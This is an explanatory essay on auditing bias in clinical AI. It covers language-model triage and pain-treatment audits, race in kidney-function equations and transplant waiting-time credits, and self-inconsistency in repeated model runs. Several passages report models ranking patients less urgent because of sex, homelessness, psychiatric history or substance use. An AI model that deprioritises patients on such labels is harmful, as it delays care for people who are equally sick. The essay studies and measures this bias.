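The prompt in the children's audit told the models to rank patients by clinical condition and expected resources. It listed details they must not use unless the case explicitly showed a change in clinical urgency. The list included race, language, insurance and housing, but also psychiatric history, substance use, earlier hospital stays and safety at home.

Aljohani and colleagues say that a recent hospital stay or concerns about safety at home may sometimes be clinically meaningful. A child who comes back with the same complaint a week after leaving hospital may have a complication. A nurse who suspects someone is hurting a child may not want the family to wait unobserved for four hours and then leave. So the prompt forbade the models to use information that a careful nurse might act on.

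This makes it impossible to tell whether some results show bias or good judgement. When the phrase about concerns at home was added, the original Qwen model rated the child as more urgent in 32.95% of cases, while the trained model did so in 3.69%. The trained model did far better under the prompt's rules, but the original model would have done better if the auditor had specified higher urgency as an expected change. The audit measured whether the models followed the instruction, so somebody still has to decide whether the instruction was right.

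Some phrases also fit the patients poorly, since all of them were children. For example, "active substance-use disorder with prior treatment episodes" makes no sense in a toddler's record, and a model might reasonably treat such a record as unreliable.

### Neutral phrases also changed the answers

Comparing an altered case only with the plain case can also overstate the effect of the added detail. The phrase about needing an interpreter changed the original Qwen model's answer in 25.85% of cases, but adding "English" changed it in 19.03%. A reader of an American hospital record would normally assume that the family speaks English, so that word should add almost no information. Much of the 25.85% may therefore come from adding any phrase at all, rather than from the need for an interpreter.

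The two phrases also worked in opposite directions.

| Phrase added (original Qwen model) | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.0% | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 25.9% | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Housing instability or homelessness | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

In the housing rows, the rates of change are nearly identical, but the changes go in opposite directions. When stable housing changed the urgency rating, it almost always lowered it, while unstable housing mostly raised it. An auditor who looked only at the rates would conclude that housing status made no difference. Comparing each phrase only with the plain case also understates the gap. Against the plain case, unstable housing raised urgency in 13 more cases per 100 than it lowered it, but the net difference between unstable and stable housing is about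 31 cases per 100.

It is better to compare the two phrases directly, case by case. Aljohani and colleagues do not report this comparison for language, and their figures imply only that the English and interpreter versions received different triage levels in somewhere between 12% and 45% of cases. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* has a suitable design for this comparison because each of its 32 details has a positive and a negative version.

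Comparing both phrases in a pair can also overturn an explanation. The trained model's highest rate of change, 13.35%, came from adding that the child arrived during a busy night or weekend, and most of these changes lowered urgency. Aljohani and colleagues are concerned that pressure on the department may have made the model rank identical children as less urgent. But the model lowered urgency more often when the department was described as quiet (9.9% of cases) than when it was described as overcrowded (6.0%). If pressure were the cause, the overcrowded description should have lowered urgency more often.

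### Patient sex

Sex is harder to exclude than insurance or crowding, because it changes which diseases a patient can have. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five models on adult cases built from the records of a Boston hospital. They made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. They counted how often the models ranked the female version as less urgent than the male one, and the reverse. The last two columns below follow from their flip rates and ratios.

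| Model | Flip rate | Female version less urgent | Male version less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

Nemotron has by far the highest flip rate but favours one sex only slightly. DeepSeek has an unremarkable flip rate, but it ranked women as less urgent more than twice as often as men. Young and Matthews also ran the cases with name, age and sex removed, which should leave the two versions of each pair identical. Nemotron's flip rate rose to 63.5% and DeepSeek's stayed at 11.9%, so many of their flips probably reflect unstable answers rather than an effect of sex. However, DeepSeek's tendency to rank women lower disappeared, so the evidence that sex affects its rankings comes from the direction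 of its flips, not their number.

Instructions to ignore demographics, like those in the children's audit, did not reliably help. They left DeepSeek's preference almost unchanged and raised GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%.

Young and Matthews excluded pregnancy-related cases and complaints about organs that only one sex has, since swapping the patient's sex would create impossible patients. Many of the remaining complaints can have causes specific to one sex. A 25-year-old woman who faints with pain low in her abdomen may be bleeding from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can kill within hours. A man with the same symptoms cannot have this condition, so a model may be right to rank her as more urgent. Similarly, sudden groin pain in a young man can mean a twisted testicle, which surgeons have only hours to save. A flip rate counts even a justified change in these cases as sensitivity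 to sex.

Pregnancy might explain an odd difference between age groups. Gemini ranked women as less urgent 0.91 times as often as men among patients aged 18 to 44, but 2.13 times as often among patients over 65. If the model was more cautious about young women because they might be pregnant, this could have offset a general tendency to rank women lower. Young and Matthews did not test this explanation.

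DeepSeek ranked women with abdominal pain as less urgent 2.41 times as often as it did men. Possible pregnancy cannot explain this gap, because it is a reason to rank women as more urgent. The largest gap was in chest pain, where DeepSeek ranked the female version as less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10.

Heart attacks are more common in men, so sex is evidence about the cause of chest pain, but it may not be enough to change the triage level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heart attacks cause 6% of men's cases of chest pain with certain findings and 3% of women's, and that any probability above 1% justifies level 2. Both patients then belong at level 2. Young and Matthews also cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men their age. Late treatment may have caused some of those deaths, but the figure does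 not support making women wait. An auditor can reasonably require the same level for men and women with chest pain unless the case is close to a boundary between levels.

All five models also put too few patients of either sex at level 1. Gemini assigned level 2 to 78% of the cases that nurses had assigned to level 1. Removing the difference between men and women would not have corrected this error.

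### What happened to the patients

None of these comparisons can show whether a change in urgency would have hurt anyone. Philip Jarrett and colleagues addressed this in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (2026), a paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), the researchers took real records from hospitals in Stanford and Boston and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, though only one later got worse. They asked models which patient should go first, then changed a single detail and asked again, for a total of 221,556 tests.

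Unlike the other audits, this one can check the model's decisions against the later course of the illness, so the auditor does not have to decide beforehand whether homelessness is relevant to urgency. Adding that a patient is homeless makes the decision worse if it moves the patient who will deteriorate from first to second in the ranking, and better if it moves her from second to first.

Young and Matthews (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' university, UT Southwestern, compares the effect to the stigma that influences human staff.

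A simple count of harmful changes would exaggerate the effect of a label. If a model correctly puts the deteriorating patient first in 70 of 100 pairs, and a meaningless phrase reverses 10% of its choices at random, the phrase would reverse seven correct choices and three wrong ones, making the decisions worse without any prejudice. The results for race, language and insurance help rule out this explanation, because if adding or changing any detail were enough to cause harm, those details should have caused it too.

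The finding about homelessness seems to conflict with earlier ones. Omar and colleagues found that the label "unhoused" slightly raised urgency, and in the children's audit unstable housing made the original Qwen model more cautious. The difference may come from the task. A model that rates one patient at a time can respond to a worrying label by raising the urgency level without visibly disadvantaging anyone else, but when it must choose between two patients with similarly urgent needs, a stigmatising label may decide who comes second. Substance use gives more consistent results, since it lowered urgency in 19.9% of the original Qwen model's cases, against 10.8% for "no substance-use history".

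Choosing patients who looked equally sick makes the test sensitive to small effects. It also means the results don't show how often a label would change the order in an ordinary waiting room, where many patients clearly differ in severity.

### What outcomes cannot settle

One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether a decision was right. A patient with a 5% risk may deteriorate while one with a 10% risk recovers, and putting the second patient first would still have been correct. Auditors can therefore use outcomes to judge a model's decisions only on average, over many pairs of patients.

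The researchers also know the outcome only for the original patient, who did not have the added detail. If a housed patient deteriorated, she needed care even without the extra risks of living outside, so lowering her urgency after calling her homeless is very hard to justify. If the auditor adds the same label to a housed patient who recovered and the model raises his urgency, the change counts as a mistake when compared with his recorded outcome, although a patient who really slept outside might have deteriorated. To learn whether homelessness justifies higher urgency, researchers would need the outcomes of patients who were actually homeless.

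Those outcomes would be an imperfect measure of urgency, because they partly reflect how hospitals treated the patients. Prompt treatment can prevent a high-risk patient from deteriorating, so that in hindsight she seems to have been at low risk. If staff kept homeless patients waiting, more of them may have deteriorated for that reason. Admission is even less reliable, since a hospital may admit a homeless patient mainly because she has nowhere to recover.

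Young and Matthews checked their results on sex against how often patients were admitted, transferred or died. At each triage level DeepSeek assigned, the rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This does not show that the model is unbiased, because only about 12% of its pairs flipped and the flips partly offset each other, so they could hardly change the average for a whole level. If the calculation also counted both versions of every patient, the gap would be small almost automatically, because the women and men would be the same people with the same outcomes.

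Some harms never appear in such data. A man with a broken wrist may wait three extra hours because of a note about his psychiatric history and still recover fully. He suffered longer than the next patient, but his condition did not deteriorate, so the data contain no sign of harm. If a model always puts white patients ahead of equally sick patients of other races, and all of them recover, the objection rests on the moral judgement that equally sick patients should have an equal chance of going first, not on any difference in outcomes.

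Outcomes also can't determine how many extra false alarms are worth one fewer missed emergency. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled the effect of AI triage on 10,000 emergency visits. Under their assumptions, AI triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses but wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long the other patients would then wait. They reviewed 27 studies, and the findings on equity were projections from assumptions, so Jarrett and colleagues' use of real outcomes is unusual.

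### Requirements that run in one direction

The evidence supports a strict rule for some details and a one-sided rule for others. Under a one-sided rule, a detail may raise urgency for a stated reason but must never lower it.

| Detail | Required effect on urgency |
|---|---|
| Race, insurance, neighbourhood income | None |
| Crowding or time of arrival | None |
| Need for an interpreter | None if the history is complete |
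| Homelessness | Never lower; higher only for conditions that exposure worsens within hours |
| Psychiatric history, substance use, frequent visits | Never lower; higher if they make a dangerous cause more likely |
| Recent hospital stay for the same complaint | Never lower; higher in cases near a boundary |
| Possible danger at home | Never lower; a safe place to wait |
| Sex | None, unless it changes which dangerous causes are likely enough to matter |

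The rule for frequent visits can exclude useful information. If a patient has come in nine times with the same pain and every test was normal, a serious cause is probably less likely on the tenth visit, and a nurse could reasonably take that into account. But the label "frequent visitor" does not include the test results, and Jarrett and colleagues found that the label led models to make worse choices. The auditor can put the earlier results in the vignette and let the model use those instead.

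A child with a sprained ankle does not become a medical emergency because a nurse is worried about a parent, but staff should know about the worry before the family leaves. If the model can answer only with a triage level from 1 to 5, it has to exaggerate the injury or ignore the danger at home. A separate field for safety concerns would let the auditor require the same medical urgency in both versions of the case and an alert only in the version that mentions the nurse's worry.

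## Race in clinical prediction formulas

For decades, doctors used formulas that deliberately gave Black patients different results, whereas most audits assume race should never change a medical answer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), by Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones, collects examples. A heart failure score added three points for patients who were not Black, so it rated Black patients as less likely to die in hospital. A childbirth calculator predicted a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean for Black and Hispanic women. Newer versions leave race out. The best-studied formula in the paper estimates kidney function.

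### The kidney equation

The usual measure of kidney function is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. A high level of creatinine in the blood usually means the kidneys are filtering poorly.

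In American studies from the 1990s, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other people with the same measured kidney function (GFR), and researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass. *The Implication of Dropping Race from the MDRD Equation to Estimate GFR* (Yap, Prysyazhnyuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that the equation that followed in 1999 multiplied a Black patient's estimated GFR by 1.212. Its 2009 successor multiplied the estimate by 1.159. The same blood test result therefore gave a Black patient an estimate of kidney function 16% to 21% higher.

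This could decide who qualified for a transplant. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls to about 20. Take a man of 55 with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre. For men with a level above 0.9, the 2009 equation is

GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age (× 1.159 if Black)

The man's estimate is 17.8 if he is white, which qualifies him, and 20.7 if he is Black, which does not. A white man of his age would qualify once his creatinine reached about 3.3, but a Black man would not qualify until it reached 3.7.

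Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, calculated the delay for Black adults in a long-running American study of kidney disease. The median time from joining the study to an estimated filtration rate below 20 was 13.9 years with the race factor and 12.0 years without it. Without the factor, 127 more of the 1,616 participants would have reached that threshold.

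Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how well these patients' kidneys worked. Some had their GFR measured directly, and among those with a measured value between 20 and 25, the equation with the race factor overestimated GFR by 5.1 on average, compared with 1.3 for the equation without it. But *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used data from the same study and found that leaving race out made estimates for Black participants worse. Without race, the typical estimate was too low by 4.0 instead of 1.1, and the share of estimates within 10% of the measured value fell from 42% to 31%.

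The two findings are compatible. Hsu and colleagues fitted their own equations and averaged over a much wider range of kidney function, whereas Zelnick and colleagues focused on patients near the transplant threshold. Selecting patients for low measured kidney function also makes any estimate look too high, because some of those measurements are low by chance. Still, a race factor can improve accuracy on average and do harm at the threshold where it changes a decision.

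### The equation without race

Two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating GFR, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. In 2021 it recommended a new equation, which researchers had fitted to the old data without race. For the same group of men, it is

GFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The 55-year-old man now has an estimate of 19.1 and qualifies regardless of his race. The equation still includes sex because women have less muscle on average. A woman of the same age with the same creatinine has an estimate of 14.3.

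This patient is a good case for auditing a language model. Swapping his race must not change the estimate or the advice about listing, because the US transplant system has required a race-neutral calculation since July 2022. Swapping his sex must change the estimate, so that swap serves as a positive control. The test is worth running because Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues found in 2023 that chatbots of the time sometimes repeated the old race-based formulas.

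The new equation gives the same answer for the same blood test, but its errors differ more between groups. The table shows the typical error in a separate set of 4,050 people with measured GFR. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race factor dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
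| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Treating equal patients equally can mean treating patients alike when they have equal creatinine or when they have equal kidney function (GFR). The 2021 creatinine equation meets the first requirement, and because it omits race, an audit that swaps race would find a flip rate of zero. The 2009 equation would fail that audit, but it came closer to meeting the second requirement. Williams (2023) defends it on this ground in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. If creatinine differs between groups at the same GFR, no equation based on creatinine, age and sex alone can meet both requirements.

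The last row of the table shows a possible solution. Cystatin C is another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood, and Hsu and colleagues found almost no difference in its level between Black and other participants with the same GFR (0.03%). A review of American validation studies, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations using both substances had the same average error, 1.8, in both groups, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain. Equations using cystatin C alone still overestimated GFR by about 6 in Zelnick and colleagues' patients near the transplant threshold.

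*Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (An, Mokwatsi et al., 2025) applied the 2021 equations to data from a survey of American adults. Using creatinine alone, instead of creatinine and cystatin C together, moved about 25% of Black participants to a worse stage of kidney disease, compared with 13% to 15% of other participants.

A lower estimate of kidney function can lead to earlier care, but it can also rule out drugs that doctors avoid when the kidneys are weak. Harvard Medical School's *Analysis forecasts effects of new race-free kidney-function testing* projects that about 222,000 Black adults may need lower doses or need to avoid certain medicines, while 1.47 million other adults may no longer need such adjustments. The effect may be small for some drugs. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*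 examined diabetes medicines in 300 Black patients and found that the new equation made little difference to dosing or eligibility.

*Performance of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations across ethnic groups* (Gama, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, suggests that the American argument over the race factor missed other problems. It compared five equations, none with a race factor, in 15,879 British patients. The 2021 equation was the least accurate, with 70.1% of estimates within 30% of the measured value, against 86.0% for a Swedish equation. It did worst for South Asian patients (58.3%), whom the old American formula had classed as "not Black". Most of the patients came from cancer and blood disease clinics, where illness can reduce muscle and so make creatinine misleadingly low. Among patients referred by kidney specialists, the 2021 equation did better (81.3%)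 but was still the least accurate.

### Giving back waiting time

Changing the formula did not restore the years of waiting time that Black patients had already lost on the transplant list. In January 2023, the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to search old records and credit these patients with the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral calculation, as OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains.

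Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues examined the policy's results in March 2026. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a median credit of 1.7 years (HealthDay, 2026), close to the 1.9-year delay that Zelnick and colleagues had calculated. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. It fell just as fast for everyone else, so the decline does not show that the policy stopped working. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund said that the credits repaid a historical debt and that getting onto the list is still the main obstacle.

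Transplant rates for other patients did not change significantly. This is reassuring, but it does not prove that the credits disadvantaged no one. Because the supply of kidneys is limited, moving one patient up the waiting list pushes others down, and the overall rise in transplants during the study may have masked that effect.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received credit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Some patients learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed, so the formula had never delayed them, and some hospitals may have lacked the resources to find old test results. Patients at those hospitals may have lost time that nobody can now document.

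### The case for using race

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions*, defend keeping race in formulas for the sake of patients who need a decision today. They argue that a doctor who wants the best result for each patient should use any characteristic that changes the probability of illness, and that race is no exception.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a screening test is worth doing when the risk of disease is above 5%. Among patients who match on every other recorded factor, the risk is 3% for white patients and 8% for Black patients. A formula without race gives them all the same estimate, between 3% and 8%. The doctor will then either test white patients who don't need it or fail to test Black patients who do. Race, like any other detail, improves the decision only when the two risks fall on different sides of the threshold.

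Soroush Saghafian, who studied breast cancer, lung cancer and cardiovascular disease, told Harvard Kennedy School that including race improves predictions but that the benefit is "not as large as people think".

Including race in a formula can also help correct for unequal records. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) studied the risk of colorectal cancer in 77,836 American adults. Reported family history of the disease predicted cancer less well for Black participants, perhaps because their relatives' illnesses had more often gone undiagnosed or unrecorded. A formula without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race corrected this and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening. An auditor who required the risk score to stay the same when race was changed would have rejected the formula that served Black patients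 better.

Sara Khor and colleagues found something similar in 2023 when predicting whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery. A formula that left out race missed about 12% of recurrences in Hispanic patients and 3% in white patients. Adding race changed those rates to about 9% and 8%. The gap narrowed mostly because the formula got worse for white patients, so this result is weaker support for the view that using race helps everyone.

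### The case against

One objection is that race is a poor proxy for biology. In An and colleagues' data, Black adults in the American sample had more creatinine than others (0.97 against 0.85). In the South African sample of healthy people in their twenties, Black participants had slightly less than white ones (0.72 against 0.76), although both groups' kidneys cleared it at about the same rate. The samples differ in age and health, but a factor that reflected something biological about being Black should not change direction between countries.

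The American factor would also have made the equation less accurate in Britain. Gama and colleagues found that the 2009 equation without the factor already gave results that were too high by 4.5 on average for Black patients. Multiplying by 1.159 would have raised the average error to about 17. Even within the United States, the formula had only two categories, "Black" and "not Black", and there was no agreed way to classify a patient with one Black parent.

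Defenders can reply that a crude proxy may still predict better than no proxy in the population it came from. Hsu and colleagues' results support them. Genetic ancestry worked as well as race in that study, which suggests that the creatinine difference among Americans doesn't come only from how people are labelled. This reply justifies using a race factor only in populations where someone has tested it, and only while the test remains current.

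A second objection is that a formula can make past inequality look natural. If Black women have had fewer successful vaginal births after a caesarean because hospitals supported them less well, using a calculator based on those outcomes may lead more of them to have surgery. Later data will then seem to confirm the prediction. There is a social harm too. One critic, Jones, told The EDU Ledger that using race in medicine sets "a pernicious precedent" because it encourages people to think that race is real.

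Manski and Mullahy answer that race is a temporary substitute for factors such as pollution, to be dropped once doctors can measure those factors directly. Manski and colleagues also extended their model to include prevention aimed at the social causes of disease, and reached the same basic conclusions. Using race as a temporary substitute is easier to defend for diagnosis than for prognosis, a distinction that an essay published by Inverse also draws. How well a patient's kidneys filter today doesn't depend on later care, but the chance of a successful birth depends partly on how the hospital treats the mother. A hospital that accepts a lower chance as a fact about her may never try to raise it.

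The strongest practical argument for dropping race is that doctors can often measure the cause instead. Cystatin C shows that this can work, but the right measurement can be hard to find. Researchers used to attribute the racial difference in creatinine to muscle mass. When Hsu and colleagues accounted for body composition and the creatinine in patients' urine, the difference shrank only from 12.8% to 8.7%, so replacing race with muscle mass would have left most of the error in place.

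### An algorithm that never used race

A model whose output does not change with race can also be seriously biased. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and patients with the highest predictions entered the programme.

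Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to it. As a result, Black patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at that score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

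A counterfactual audit would have found nothing wrong, because race was not an input and swapping it could not change the score. The algorithm also predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an accuracy check would have found no problem either, as long as the auditor accepted cost as the right outcome to predict. Manski and colleagues' rule also depends on the choice of outcome, because better predictions help patients only if they predict what patients need.

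Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the actual health of Black and white patients with the same score. They then worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%. Swapping a phrase cannot replace this kind of comparison, but an auditor of a language model could make it using real records with a good measure of need.

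### Whether race can change on its own

Some critics object to the swap itself. In a typical swap, *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) replaced each patient's ethnicity with four alternatives in 1,001 admission notes from intensive care, left the rest of the note unchanged, and measured how the models' predictions of death and length of stay moved. The study specified which direction of change would be correct for vital signs but not for ethnicity, although it included ethnicity partly because of its association with those outcomes.

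The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that this kind of comparison wrongly treats race as something added to a person who would otherwise be the same, as a drug is in a trial. In her view, race consists partly of social facts, such as where people could live, how institutions have treated them and what others assume about them. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made a similar argument about sex in 2020. They argued that many variables that causal graphs show as effects of a social category are part of what the category is.

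An experimenter can change a cause while holding one of its effects fixed, but cannot change a thing while holding fixed the parts that make it what it is. A bachelor, for example, cannot become married and stay single. If race is partly made up of a history of exclusion, it is unclear what it would mean for a Black patient to have a white patient's entire social history. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, conclude that social categories often do not allow the kind of change that counterfactual fairness requires.

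Changing a patient's race in a record can also change the situation that the rest of the record describes, even if the auditor keeps the wording the same. For example, a note might say that a patient has twice declined surgery. If he is Black and his family remembers mistreatment at that hospital, the doctor may need to ask about trust. If he is white, the same words may point more towards fear of the operation.

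Defenders of audits reply that auditors change only a signal of race, such as the word "Black" or a name, not anyone's race, and then observe the response. James Greiner and Donald Rubin made this argument in 2011 for studies of discrimination by people, where the experimenter can change what a decision-maker perceives. The reply is sound because measuring a model's response to one word requires no theory of race.

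Even if this reply is right, the result applies only to the signal the auditor used, not to every other cue to a patient's race. The signal affects the model's answer only because of what the model has learned to associate with it, which may include illness rates, poverty and prejudice. The experiment measures the combined effect of these associations, so the auditor still has to decide, on medical and moral grounds, which of them can legitimately influence the answer. Kohler-Hausmann's main point still holds, because calling a response discriminatory requires a judgement about how people ought to treat one another, and that judgement does not follow from the size of an effect.

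Auditors should word their conclusions with this in mind. The critics' objection does not affect the claim that "replacing 'white' with 'Black' changed 6% of the predictions." But even a flip rate of zero would not establish that "the model treats Black patients fairly," because that claim is about people whose records and access to care already differ.

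## Race in pain treatment and the model's own inconsistency

Researchers disagree about whether race should ever enter a prediction formula, but hardly anyone defends giving a Black patient with a broken leg less pain relief than a white patient with the same break. Race therefore must not change the model's pain rating or the drug it recommends. This invariance is easier to state than to test, because language models often change their answers even when nothing about the patient has changed.

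Human carers do not treat pain equally across races. *Time to take stock* (2012) combined 20 years of American evidence and found racial gaps in pain treatment across settings and types of pain. In *Race and Ethnicity and Prehospital Use of Opioid or Ketamine Analgesia*, Brunson, Miller and colleagues (2023) studied more than 4.7 million ambulance encounters and found that, among injured patients with high pain scores, Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive pain relief. In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) suggest that doctors both underestimate Black patients' pain and undertreat the pain they recognise. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) found a possible cause in *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*. Half of their sample of white medical students and residents held false beliefs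 about biology, such as that Black people have thicker skin, and those trainees rated a Black patient's pain lower and chose less suitable treatment. According to *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, trainees who rejected the beliefs showed no bias in treatment. A model trained on such doctors' writing could have picked up the same habits.

### An audit of 24 configurations

In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where each configuration was one model at one reasoning setting. The models ranged from small open models that a hospital can run itself to small commercial models from earlier generations (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). All 24 configurations answered six cases that the researchers drafted with an AI model's help, and 17 configurations also answered 50 clinician-written cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset.

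Each case came in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex ("a 38-year-old Black woman"), and another signalled them through a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller or, for Q-Pain, decided whether to offer an opioid and at which of two doses. Young and Matthews compared each version with the white man's version of the same case. Where the software allowed it, they ran both versions with the same seed, a number that fixes the randomness in a model's output.

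In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain score, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of responses. The researchers then replaced the score with observed behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a leg. An auditor who leaves the score in can still test the choice of drug, but not whether a model underestimates some patients' pain.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A study can miss a real difference because it is too small, so Young and Matthews also set equivalence margins, the limits within which a difference is small enough to ignore. They chose ten percentage points for opioid decisions and one point on the pain scale, which is half the change that usually matters to patients with chronic pain. A difference counted as equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% confidence interval lay inside the margin.

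All 574 differences in pain ratings passed. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 would have passed with a margin of a quarter of a point. The opioid results were less precise. Of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid, 229 passed at a margin of ten percentage points but only 170 at five. The first study, with four models and six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The audit is therefore good evidence that these models rated pain equally in these cases, but weaker evidence that they offered opioids equally often.

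Six comparisons remained significant under a more lenient correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered Black men an opioid ten percentage points more often than white men. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training may teach models to take particular care when a prompt states a patient's race. If the difference is real, it also violates the required invariance.

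The differences between models were much larger, as the Q-Pain results show.

| What differs | Pain rating | Opioid offered | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's race or sex (largest difference from the white man) | 0.17 points | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Reasoning effort (GPT-OSS-120B, high or low) | 0.34 to 0.38 | 8 | 16 to 19 |
| Serving set-up (Gemma 3 12B, local or online) | Up to 0.02 | 2 | 23 to 25 |
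| Configuration (lowest to highest, white man) | 0.79 | 26 | 87 |

The white man received the high dose in 6% of responses from the local copy of Gemma 3 12B and in 93% from Llama 3.2 3B. The clinical expert chose the low dose in all 50 cases, so Llama treated patients equally but almost always gave a higher dose than the expert did. A high dose may sometimes be appropriate, but the two models cannot both be right about most of these patients. The two copies of Gemma had the same weights but differed in numerical precision, software and provider. A hospital that relies on an audit of one copy may therefore be using another that prescribes quite differently.

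### What the null result leaves open

The Q-Pain cases can reveal bias in a model. Q-Pain, the 2021 paper that introduced them, found significant differences by race and gender in the answers of GPT-2 and GPT-3. This result is a rough positive control, although those models answered in a different format.

Few of the cases are difficult to decide, however. The expert would have offered an opioid in every one, and nine of the 17 configurations offered one to the white man at least 95% of the time. A slight tendency to doubt Black patients would rarely change the answer in such cases. It would matter more for a patient with back pain and a normal scan, where a doctor could reasonably prescribe an opioid or not. Young and Matthews also left out the dataset's five cases in which the right answer is to withhold the opioid, so the audit can't show whether models prescribe unneeded opioids more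 readily to some patients than to others.

Equal pain ratings can also be weak evidence that a model is unbiased. For each of the six original cases, Llama 3.2 3B gave the same rating every time, whoever the patient was. Short prompts and answers leave out much of pain care, including how long patients wait. Real notes contain insurance details, dialect and sometimes disparaging remarks, none of which the audit varied. Young and Matthews wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first study's data and describe all the results as exploratory.

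### How often a model disagrees with itself

In September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose software also contains the registry of defensible differences, published measurements of the instability floor, which is how often identical runs disagree. They ran each of 16 invented cases ten times, with the patient described in identical words, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions each time. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so there were 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The main model, identified in the software as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of them, or 8.7%.

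The floor ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances. The prompt gave no criteria for when to advise caution, so the vague question may explain part of the disagreement. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of this range, so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size.

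The main model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. The other 21 were probably close calls, the kind of decision that a patient's race could most easily change.

Auditors can reduce the floor but may not be able to remove it. Turning off random sampling eliminated disagreement in three of four models that ran locally, while one online model still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main model's floor. Both methods also change what the auditor is testing, so the results may not apply to a hospital system that gives one randomly sampled answer.

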